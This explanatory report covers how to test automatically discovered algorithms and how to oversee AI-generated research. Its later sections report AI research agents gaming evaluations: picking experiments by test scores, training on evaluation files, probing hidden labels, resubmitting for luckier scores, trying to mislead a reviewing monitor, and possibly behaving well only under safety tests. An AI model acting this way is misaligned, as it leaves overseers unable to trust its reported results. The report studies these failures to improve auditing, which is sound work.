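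Deploying AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule at one company is a weak test of generality, because all the jobs come from that company's users and run on its own machines. Another data centre might have different bottlenecks, or already use a better scheduler than the one AlphaEvolve's rule improved on. A list of deployed algorithms also leaves out evolved programs that scored well in a simulator and then failed in live tests, so a new user can't use it to estimate how likely a program with a high simulator score is to work in practice.

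### What the successful algorithms have in common

VentureBeat points out that AlphaEvolve's main successes at Google all came in areas with "airtight metrics", where a computer can measure whether one program is better than another. A precise score helps a search find good programs, but it isn't enough to predict which ones will work elsewhere. FunSearch's rule c14 and ERADS also came from problems with precise scores, and both did poorly outside the conditions they were developed for.

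Simplicity and familiar ingredients don't explain which algorithms work on new problems either. Novikov and colleagues describe the scheduling rule as simple and readable, and Lion fits on one line, but c14 is also short. Sun and colleagues compared their seven rewritten functions with the code of 60 competition solvers and found a similar idea to each function in at least one solver, but ERADS also consists mostly of known parts.

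The successes and failures differ most clearly in how well the development problems represented the later ones. AutoModSAT's solvers kept their gains on new instances of the same families but became unreliable on other families. The optimisers that van Stein and Bäck evolved on five-variable problems lost their lead on problems with ten and twenty variables. DiscoRL, which had the most varied development data of these examples, also succeeded on the most varied new tasks. This pattern comes from only a few studies with different measures, and it has exceptions, since 49 of the 110 SAT transfers beat the original solver.

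Successful algorithms also tend to have modest leads once competing methods are well tuned. AutoModSAT's lead on unseen instances was 7% or less in four of five families, and Lion had no clear lead. The Hamiltonian cycle solver and the methods for Kernel Tuner did better, so large gains are possible, especially where existing methods are poorly suited to the problem.

The search systems have proved more general than most of the algorithms they produce. AutoModSAT made a different solver for each dataset, and AlphaEvolve wrote separate programs for scheduling, kernels and databases. For a new kind of problem, running a new search will therefore often work better than reusing an existing algorithm, but the new algorithm will need its own test on unseen instances.

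## Tests a research pipeline cannot tune to

In most of the studies described so far, the people who developed an algorithm also chose the test instances, the competing algorithms and how to summarise the results. Even careful developers can make these choices in their own favour without noticing. Some research communities therefore leave the choices to an organiser or tester who has no stake in the outcome.

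### The SAT Competition

The SAT Competition has compared SAT solvers since 2002. Every team in its main track must submit 20 formulas that no earlier competition has used. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers received 1,260 new formulas from 27 authors and discarded those that the old solver MiniSat could solve within ten minutes. From the rest, they drew at most 14 per author at random and kept 300. They then added 100 formulas from earlier years. They didn't run any of the competing solvers during the selection. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per formula, and an unsolved formula counted as 10,000 seconds.

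A team that has seen only a small part of the test gains little by tuning its solver to particular formulas. Separate programs check every solution and proof, and in 2020 the organisers disqualified six of 64 entries for wrong solutions and moved four out of the main track for invalid proofs. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* limits each author to four solvers in the main track, so a team can't enter a hundred variants and report only the one that happened to score best. Teams can't change or withdraw a solver after the final deadline, so bad results also become public.

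The formulas aren't completely secret. The SAT Competition (2026) scheduled the deadline for formulas on 19 April and for solvers on 26 April, which gave each team a week to tune its solver to its own 20 formulas. The competition also asks, on its *Benchmarks* page, that the team's own solver be able to handle at least ten of the 20 within an hour each. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers used at most 20 formulas per participant in a test of 400. A team's own formulas therefore made up at most 5% of the test, but the winner solved 327 formulas and the runner-up 321, so that 5% could in principle decide the result.

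CoCo, a contest for programs that analyse systems of rewriting rules, avoids this problem. In 2026, teams had to finish repairing their programs by 15 July, and the organisers accepted secret problems until 16 July, eight days before the contest. Choosing problems at random also protects against organisers who favour a particular solver, provided that others can repeat the draw. The French laboratory CRIL chose instances this way for a related contest in 2026, and its *Benchmarks selection* gives the program and random seed it used.

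Solvers written with help from language models have already won under the SAT Competition's rules. One of them won in 2025, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026). Green and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. Their evaluation server ran every attempt on all the formulas but returned results for only 80% of them, so even unlimited submissions gave the agent no information about the other 20%. They built a general solver from more than 100 early specialized solvers, and it won what they call the "SAT track" in 2026. This was probably the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) names a different solver as the winner of the main track.

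A team can also run such a test on its own, but the evidence is weaker. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, evolved whole solvers on the 2024 formulas and then ran them on the 2025 set. Their three best solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, compared with 334 and 331 for the top two official entries on the same computers. The gain carried over to a new year's formulas. But official entrants have to name their solvers before the results are known, which matters when a search has run for 70 rounds and left many versions to choose from.

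These contests take a lot of computing. The 2025 main track gave 26 solvers up to 5,000 seconds on each of 400 formulas, which could have taken up to 1.6 processor-years, excluding proof checking. SMT-COMP, a contest for a richer kind of formula, took 9.98 processor-years in 2025. For 2026, its organisers reduced the number of formulas and drew them from the previous year's public library. Entrants could therefore study the whole library in advance, but they didn't know which formulas the organisers would draw.

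SMT-COMP also has a rule that would suit code evolution. If a solver built on an existing one adds only a marginal improvement, the existing solver gets the credit.

### AlgoPerf's tuning budgets

A contest for training neural networks also has to control tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of AlgoPerf, a competition that drew 18 entries from ten teams. Entrants may supply only four functions, such as the one that updates the network's parameters, and the organisers' code does the rest. The score depends on how quickly networks reach a set level of performance on eight tasks, including image recognition and translation.

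In one division, each entry specifies a single range of settings for all the tasks. The organisers draw five combinations from that range and count only the fastest. They do this five times and take the median. In the other division, an entry has to work without outside tuning, and any time it spends finding good settings counts as training time.

After the teams have handed in their final code, the organisers also create variants of six tasks, for example by changing how a network normalises its data. An entry that fails on a variant loses its score on the original task.

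Distributed Shampoo won the first division, training networks about 28% faster on average than a baseline the organisers had tuned for the contest. The winner of the second division was 8% faster than its baseline. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, but it was more reliable than its rivals. Another entry came third by average speedup although it had valid scores on only four tasks, which shows why the organisers had to set the scoring method in advance.

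Scoring all the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics chips each. The hidden variants added to this time, but only two entries would have swapped places without them. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore suggest replacing them with one or two ordinary tasks. They acknowledge that the variants may have discouraged teams from overfitting, and the results can't show whether this happened. The case for hidden variants is stronger when programs generate the entries, because a code-evolution system would fit the eight known tasks whether or not there was a later check.

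### Opponents that generate hard instances

Hidden instances can still miss a weakness the tester didn't think of. Researchers have therefore built systems in which one program writes algorithms and another searches for instances on which those algorithms fail.

Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, describe such a system, called ASRO, as a game between solvers and generators. A solver is a heuristic, and a generator is a program that produces random instances. The score for solver $s$ against generator $g$ is

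$$U(s,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\left[\frac{V(s,x)-v^*(x)}{v^*(x)}\right],$$

where $V(s,x)$ is the cost of the solver's answer on instance $x$ and $v^*(x)$ is a reference value, such as the best possible cost. The search for solvers tries to make this gap small, and the search for generators tries to make it large. Each of the eight rounds has four steps:

1. ASRO tests every solver in its pool against every generator and puts the average gaps in a table.
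2. It calculates how often each side should use each of its programs if the other side responds as well as it can.
3. A language model evolves a new solver against this mixture of generators, and a new generator against the mixture of solvers.
4. Both new programs join the pools, and the old ones stay.

Suppose one solver has gaps of 2% and 10% against two generators, and another has gaps of 8% and 4%. The calculation gives the generators equal weight, the first solver a weight of one third and the second two thirds, and the average gap is 6%. The next solver has to beat 6% on an equal mixture of both kinds of instance. If it does poorly on one kind, it has to do very well on the other.

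Ke and colleagues compared ASRO with EoH, which used the same method of program search but trained on a fixed distribution. The table shows the average gaps on standard test problems:

| Test problems | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, Weibull sizes | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing, hard set, random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Bin packing, hard set, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Round trips through more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
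| Vehicle routing, set X | 25.71% | 13.65% |

ASRO did better than EoH on every test, and also when both systems had the same amount of time. Its largest gain in bin packing came when the items arrived in order of size, where EoH did no better than the best-fit heuristic. ASRO's routing rule was still 13.65% worse than PyVRP, the existing solver that supplied the reference values. The results therefore support a claim about how to train heuristics more strongly than a claim about the heuristics themselves.

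Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, use a grid to keep the instances varied. Each side of the grid stands for a measurable feature, such as how tightly the cities in a routing problem cluster. A cell holds up to three instances with similar features and the heuristic that does best on them. One round goes like this:

1. The system picks two heuristics that win in distant parts of the grid.
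2. A language model writes a program that alters instances, and an evolutionary search uses it to find instances on which the first heuristic does much worse than the second, and then the reverse.
3. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, separates the instances that each heuristic wins.
4. The system puts the new instances into the grid and gives each affected cell to the better heuristic. A language model writes down why each heuristic wins where it does.
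5. A language model uses these notes to combine the two heuristics into a new one.
6. It also adapts a successful heuristic to a part of the grid that has had few updates.

The system finishes by selecting a small set of complementary heuristics. It runs all of them on each test instance and keeps the best answer. Gungordu and colleagues trained on round trips through 50 cities and tested on 200. With GPT-5-nano as the language model, a set of five heuristics had an average gap of 10.96%, compared with 14.05% for the best competing system.

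MOSAIC was also trained on knapsack problems, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The training problems had 100 items and the largest test problems had 500. On these, MOSAIC's team of five had a gap of 0.118% and its team of three had a gap of 0.177%. A simple hand-designed rule had a gap of 0.135% on its own, which was better than the team of three.

The average gap on the routing problems grew by 7% when Gungordu and colleagues kept the instances fixed, and by 37% when they replaced the grid with an ordinary population. MOSAIC's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from keeping many specialists, and less from searching for difficult instances.

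### What keeps the generator from becoming narrow

A generator rewarded only for difficulty may find one trick and repeat it. In Ke and colleagues' snapshot of the bin-packing game, a single generator had most of the weight. Its lists seemed easy to pack at first but later left awkward gaps. ASRO guards against this in two ways. It keeps old generators in the pool, so a solver that can no longer handle them becomes vulnerable again, and it always draws some training instances from a fixed, ordinary generator. In Ke and colleagues' tests, a version that kept only the latest solver and generator beat EoH but did worse than the full system.

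MOSAIC rewards variety directly, and its generator filled 33% of the grid, versus about 3.5% for two simpler evolutionary generators. But people choose the grid's features, and instances can vary in all of them while sharing a property that nobody measured. For example, a grid based on the size of database tables and the spread of their values would not have revealed that GenDB-V's engines relied on dbgen's row numbers.

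A generator can also exploit the measurement. When ASRO can't find the best possible packing, it uses a lower bound on the number of bins as the reference value. If that bound is well below the optimum, the instance appears to have a large gap even when the solver packs it perfectly. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that approximate reference values add noise to the game.

A generator can't replace an independent test. Once a heuristic has trained against a generator, that generator's instances are development data. A tester could instead run a new generator after the developers freeze their code. This would be a good way to find failures, but it wouldn't estimate average performance well because the instances would be much harder than those in ordinary use.

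### Registration

Developers who don't enter a contest can still commit themselves in advance. They deposit the final code with a third party or publish its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if the code changes. They also state which problems the claim covers, which rival algorithm they will compare with and how they will summarise the results. Medical researchers make similar commitments when they register a clinical trial.

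This prevents developers from choosing the comparison after seeing the results. Suppose that a new heuristic is no better than the old one and its developers compare the two on 20 independent classes of problems. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false success, the probability of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

A paper that reports only the successful class would look convincing. With registration, readers can see that there were 19 others.

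The registration should also say how many candidates the search tried, so that readers can allow for selection bias. An automated pipeline can count its candidates more reliably than a person can, since it already stores every program and score. The count should include candidates from earlier searches that the developers abandoned.

The best evidence that registration matters comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes in the trials may have contributed to the drop.

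Registration takes little effort, but it depends on the developers' honesty. If they hold the test data, they could run the comparison privately and register it only if it succeeds. Registration therefore works best when a separate tester holds the data.

### Contests and explanations

Even a perfectly fair comparison of algorithms doesn't explain why one performs better. In *Testing Heuristics* (1995), John Hooker compared most studies of heuristics to track meets. He argued that the results depend heavily on how well people program and tune their methods, and that researchers who spend months polishing code for a race learn little about algorithms. Standard test problems make this worse because researchers start designing methods to suit them.

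Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead, in which the researcher proposes a reason why a method works, derives a prediction and varies one property of the instances to test it. Hooker and Vinay did this for a rule that SAT solvers used to decide which variable to try next. The usual explanation was that the rule chose values likely to lead to a solution. Their experiments contradicted this and supported another explanation, that the rule simplified the remaining problem. They used the second explanation to design better rules.

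FunSearch's packing rule c12 avoids gaps too small for any later item. If that is why it beats best fit, its lead should shrink as smaller items become more common. A researcher could test this by generating lists whose smallest item has size 20, 15, 10 or 5 and leaving everything else unchanged. The result would help users predict whether the rule suits their own lists, which a ranking on a fixed benchmark can't do.

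Kasimbeg and colleagues accept this limitation for AlgoPerf, saying it shows how well training algorithms work but not why. Contests are still useful to someone who just needs a fast solver, and they can show when a plausible explanation doesn't lead to better performance. Claiming that an algorithm contains a reusable idea requires an experiment of Hooker's kind.

*Benchmarking in Optimization*, a 2020 guide by Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, covers both purposes. It begins with the goal of the study, because that determines which problems, rival algorithms and performance measures are suitable. It then discusses how to design the experiments, analyze and present the results, and make them reproducible.

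### A protocol for a new scheduling heuristic

Suppose a pipeline has produced a rule for assigning jobs to computers, and its developers claim that the rule needs fewer machine-hours than existing schedulers. Each instance is one day's record of jobs from one cluster, a group of computers that share a scheduler. The numbers are illustrative, and the assumptions behind them should be checked in a small pilot study.

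1. **Define the problem.** Before the search, the developers and an independent tester write down which kinds of cluster the claim covers, how long a job may wait, and the smallest gain worth having, here 1%.
2. **Divide the instances.** The developers receive 20 days from each of ten clusters, or 200 instances. The tester keeps 20 later days from each of the same clusters, and ten days from each of 20 other clusters. These are two hidden sets of 200.
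3. **Search and keep a log.** The pipeline tries 1,000 candidates on the 200 development instances, which takes 200,000 simulated days.
4. **Tune the rivals.** The tester tries up to 1,000 settings for each of three rivals: the scheduler now in use, the program from which the search started, and a simple rule with two thresholds. The one that does best on the development instances becomes the main rival.
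5. **Freeze and register.** The developers submit one heuristic and the number of candidates. They register two comparisons with the main rival, first on the familiar clusters and then on the new ones. The second counts only if the first succeeds, which keeps the risk of any false success at 5%.
6. **Run the test.** The tester runs all four programs five times on each of the 400 hidden instances, or 8,000 simulated days. A comparison succeeds if the 95% confidence interval for the gain lies entirely above zero.
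7. **Look for failures.** The tester renames the jobs and reorders the list of computers in 50 instances, which should make no difference. A generator then searches for hard instances for a day, and the tester publishes the 20 worst results separately.
8. **Test the explanation.** This step applies only if the developers claim a new idea, for example that the rule saves machines by keeping room for large jobs. The tester generates 40 instances at each of five proportions of large jobs, and runs the heuristic with and without that part.
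9. **Repeat the test elsewhere.** Another organisation writes the heuristic again from its description and compares it with its own tuned scheduler, on 100 days from at least five of its own clusters.

The number of new clusters matters more than the number of days, because days from the same cluster resemble each other. The tester should therefore average the gain within each new cluster and calculate the confidence interval from the 20 averages. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$, the required number of clusters is about

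$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those averages. With $\sigma=1.5$ and $\delta=1$ percentage point, this gives 18, and 20 allows for the extra uncertainty of a small sample. On the familiar clusters the days themselves are the sample, since the claim covers only those ten clusters.

A heuristic that passes only the first comparison is specialized to the ten clusters, which may be all their owner needs. Passing both is good evidence that it works on other clusters of the kind defined in step 1.

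### Whether such rules slow useful work

A pipeline can produce new algorithms in hours, and these tests could delay them. In the example, the hidden test takes only 4% as many simulated days as the search. Tuning the rivals could take up to three times as many simulated days as the search, but it needs no language model, and the tester can reuse the tuned rivals for the next heuristic. A rule with two thresholds will also need far fewer than 1,000 trials to tune.

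Fresh data are harder to supply, because repeated tests use up the hidden instances and few organisations can offer records from 20 new clusters every month. Developers should therefore screen candidates on their own held-out set and send the tester only those they want others to rely on.

Many results don't need the whole protocol. A circle packing needs only an exact check and a comparison with earlier records. A company that wants a scheduler only for itself can skip the new clusters and the outside re-test. It can also try the heuristic on a small share of its machines while the other tests run, as long as it can switch back quickly. Organisers can drop a rule that takes more resources than it is worth, as Kasimbeg and colleagues propose for the hidden variants.

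The SAT Competition's rules haven't kept out AI-written algorithms. Green and colleagues' specialist solvers took an average of an hour and a half to produce. The general solver built from their prototypes had to meet the same deadline and pass the same proof checks as every other entry.

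## Overseeing AI-generated science

An independent tester can judge a finished algorithm without knowing how anyone found it. Some AI systems now produce whole studies, from proposing a hypothesis and choosing the data to running the experiments and writing the paper. These systems make many of the choices that contests and registration take away from developers, and someone who reads only the paper can't see how they made those choices.

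### Four failures in automated research

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The second had already written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have been in any language model's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether the correct label is accept or reject. Because they controlled the data, they could test for each failure separately.

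The first test examined how AI systems choose benchmarks. The researchers gave each system a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names, and asked it to choose four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best known score on each dataset, which reveals the easy ones, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, 18% did. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it made a selection, it took the first four datasets on the list.

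Researchers tested two systems for data leakage, which occurs when information about the test answers gets into the training. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method without leaked information couldn't reliably score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data in its 20 runs. But in seven of the 40 runs, the system used only part of the dataset or made up its own, and the papers didn't always disclose this. Three of those seven runs reported 100% accuracy.

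To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and planted errors that lowered one of them. Neither system favoured whichever measure gave the higher score. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, even when it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead.

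The clearest failure was selection after the fact. Both systems have an internal step that picks the most promising experiment and has access to test results. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score.

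| System | Picked the best experiment, original scores | The same, test scores reversed | Picked the worst, original scores | The same, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

A sound procedure would have chosen the same experiment both times. Both systems ran on language models that are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily fix this fault, though, because the selection step would still see the test results. Developers can fix it by hiding those results from the selection step.

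### Higher scores from flawed methods

SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarises an October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks, which found at least one methodological failure in most of the agents' solutions. Stronger models and more elaborate agent systems didn't prevent these failures. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher reported accuracy, so a user who picks the solution with the highest reported accuracy is more likely to pick one with leakage.

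Leakage can be hard to notice. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) describes a classic case from medicine in which researchers used all their samples to select the genes that best predicted a disease before estimating the error. The test samples had already influenced the selection, so the estimate was far too optimistic. People made such mistakes long before AI agents did. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reports of errors from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers in total, and every report involved leakage.

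Hidden test data expose many, but not all, of these mistakes. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents repeatedly attempted one prediction task, and some broke the rules by training on a labelled file meant for evaluation. Those runs scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on a hidden test, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. The file came from the same year as the hidden data, so training on it probably improved the predictions. The scores were accurate, but they didn't show that the agents had found a better method.

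A successful replication can mislead in a similar way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent asked to reproduce a paper on classifying signals. The agent generated its own data by giving each class a characteristic curve and adding noise. One step of its method fitted the same type of curve to each noisy signal, which almost directly recovered the class. Accuracy rose by 28.8 percentage points at this step, exactly as in the original paper, and the agent took this as confirmation, as would a reviewer who compared only the numbers.

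The written papers have further problems. In a study by Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories, 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects and none met all the criteria that scientists had set, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyses 540 judgments of agent-written papers, probably four for each of the same 135. The papers failed 52% of checks on whether the text matched the code, 38% of checks on whether numbers could be traced to their source, and only 5% of checks for selective reporting. The low rate of selective reporting doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues, because a system can choose an experiment by its test score and then describe that experiment honestly.

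### Whether agents find methods that generalise

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents invent methods when they can't use the usual shortcuts. The benchmark has 140 research tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change only one part of a system, such as the optimiser or the training objective. It receives the code of at least three strong human methods, and its own method must work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, so a method that fails in one scores badly overall.

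On each measure, the worst human method gets 0 points and the best gets 50. The best human methods averaged 42.6 across the benchmark, rather than 50, because different methods win in different settings. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, although it beat the human methods in optimisation and robotics.

Those models date from early 2026. By August, newer models had scored higher but were still far from solving the benchmark, according to *Auto-Research「终极大考」* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Another test suggests that agents have kept improving. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) deletes the main contribution of a computer science paper from its code and asks an agent to replace it, with the deleted code as the standard to meet. The agent cannot see the test workloads. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, but 16 of the 48 tasks were never passed by any agent.

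Lyu and colleagues also tested whether more searching helps. They gave two search methods, including the open-source code-evolution system OpenEvolve, the scores for only two of the three settings. Scores in those two settings held steady or rose, while performance in the hidden setting fell. By contrast, when ordinary agents had at most three test runs, the gap between familiar settings and an unfamiliar one narrowed for most models as the agent revised its method.

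Some agents raised their scores by making the model larger, and a few of these submissions beat the best human method. Lyu and colleagues therefore reject any model above a size limit. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Critics of metaphor-based optimisers have struggled with the same problem for two decades.

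### Proofs scale better than experiments

Oversight is much easier when a computer can check the result, as in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

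For the 325 or so papers whose proofs are already in code, a person mainly has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. The other 400 need expert readers, or someone to translate their proofs into code. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), but its failures don't weaken the successful proofs.

If the 722 manuscripts had proposed new ways to train neural networks, failed attempts would matter because of selection bias, and each method would need a new experiment. The computing might be affordable. Running all 140 MLS-Bench tasks once takes about 705 hours on an H100 (a common AI chip), or about five hours per task. At that rate, 100 chips could test 722 methods on one task each in about a day and a half. But Lyu and colleagues shrank some tasks to reduce the computing required, and a method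 that works on those may fail on larger models. Fresh test data are also limited.

### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported that agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 had outperformed human researchers at Anthropic on one such problem. The problem is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

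$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}.$$

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that reaches 75% accuracy has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chat answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

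The results on new tasks were mixed. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming data, changing only their settings. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in programming. The second worked in mathematics but failed in programming. The researchers also tried a method with a development score of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to extract a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they tried only one way of doing so.

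The agents also exploited the evaluation in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. Some changed one test answer at a time and watched the score to find the correct label. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Methods that relied on patterns in the data even passed the tests on harder questions, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing discoveries on entirely new datasets.

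A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had better results. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and an evaluator rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability. The top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents worked with a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

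These methods also outscored 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, that comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150.

Chen and colleagues then let Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This shows that the approach can work on a production-grade model, but not that methods found on small models transfer to larger ones, because the search took place on the large model itself. The 65% is a development score and probably somewhat too high, because the search used those same conversations to choose among more than 50 attempts.

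### When the discovery is a safety method

If an evolved scheduling rule is worse than its score suggested, a company wastes some computing time and will probably notice. An ineffective safety method is more dangerous, because developers may trust its score and release a model they would otherwise have held back. The model's remaining failures may be rare, or appear only in tasks that last for days, so people may discover them late.

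A method can also improve the score without making the model safer. For example, a model might learn to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being evaluated. This is sensible, but it requires a way to measure that awareness. They also list dangers their benchmarks can't reveal, including unknown kinds of misbehaviour and damage to abilities they didn't measure. They didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training.

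Some alignment problems have no reliable score, such as finding information that a model has but doesn't include in its answers. A hidden test can't help if nobody knows the right answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, in Chen and colleagues' summary, that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because flawed human judgment lets their errors pass.

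The AI agent doing the research may also be untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 attempts produced a reported method, but the monitor may have missed other cases, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

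### Auditing the process

The first precaution is to keep the test data away from the system being tested. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a protocol in which one agent develops a solution, a second scores it on data that no other agent sees, and a third checks the records for cheating. An outside tester would give stronger protection than a developer who runs all three agents.

Hidden data wouldn't have caught the agents that trained on the evaluation file, so someone also has to examine how a system got its result. To measure how much this helps, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of the four failures they studied, half with the failure and half without. They planted the rarer failures by hand, then had a language model audit each project.

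| What the auditor received | Correct verdicts | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as random guessing when it had only the paper. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require the complete logs and code of AI-generated research. This would take authors little effort, because an automated system can record everything it does.

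An auditor with this error rate can help people choose which papers to examine, but it isn't accurate enough to accept or reject papers on its own. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers have a particular failure. The auditor would flag 78 of them, along with 270 sound papers, so only 22% of the flagged papers would have the failure. People who examined only those papers would have about a third as many to check, but they would miss 22 flawed ones. The auditor in the experiment was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and current models may do considerably better. But the researchers had altered the logs to match the failures they planted, whereas a system that hides its mistakes might leave misleading logs.

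Automatic checks on data have a similar weakness. *LeakBench* (2026) tests agents that build medical prediction models, and traces where each column of data came from. In tests on artificial data, the tracing caught forbidden columns even under new names. But it relies on the agent's own account of where the data came from, so a false account could defeat it.

Journals can measure how well their reviewers find errors by planting some in papers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put 36 errors into an agent-written paper and gave reviewers an hour to find them. The same test would work for AI reviewers. It would be especially useful when the same language model writes and reviews a paper, as in Chen and colleagues' study, because the model may miss the same mistakes in both roles.

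### Where to use scarce reviewers

AI systems can write papers much faster than people can review them, so someone has to decide which papers get a full re-test. Results that others will rely on should come first, especially safety methods for models about to be released. Unusually high scores also deserve scrutiny, since leakage tends to raise scores.

Reviewers should spend some of their effort on papers picked at random. If they examine only suspicious papers, they can't tell how often a system makes mistakes overall. If they thoroughly re-test 50 random papers from one system and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of its papers are flawed. That limit may be good enough for minor results but not for a safety method.

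### Faster replication

Automation could also raise scientific standards, because replication has usually been too expensive to do routinely. Chen and colleagues put the language-model cost of one of their agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) have agents reproduce social-science results from the published paper and the data, without the original code. If an agent's result differs, its code or the original code may contain an error, or the paper may omit a necessary detail. A journal could run such a check before sending a paper to reviewers.

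Agents can also repeat an analysis many times to see whether its conclusion is stable. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* applied such tests to OpenAI's Codex on 11 real datasets. In six, the evidence for a positive conclusion was weak, although a single run could have reached that conclusion. The agents' stated confidence was a poor indicator of how stable their findings were.

Complete logs would also help researchers avoid repeating each other's failed attempts, which usually go unpublished. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every failed attempt by default. Developers would need to release these records for others to use them.

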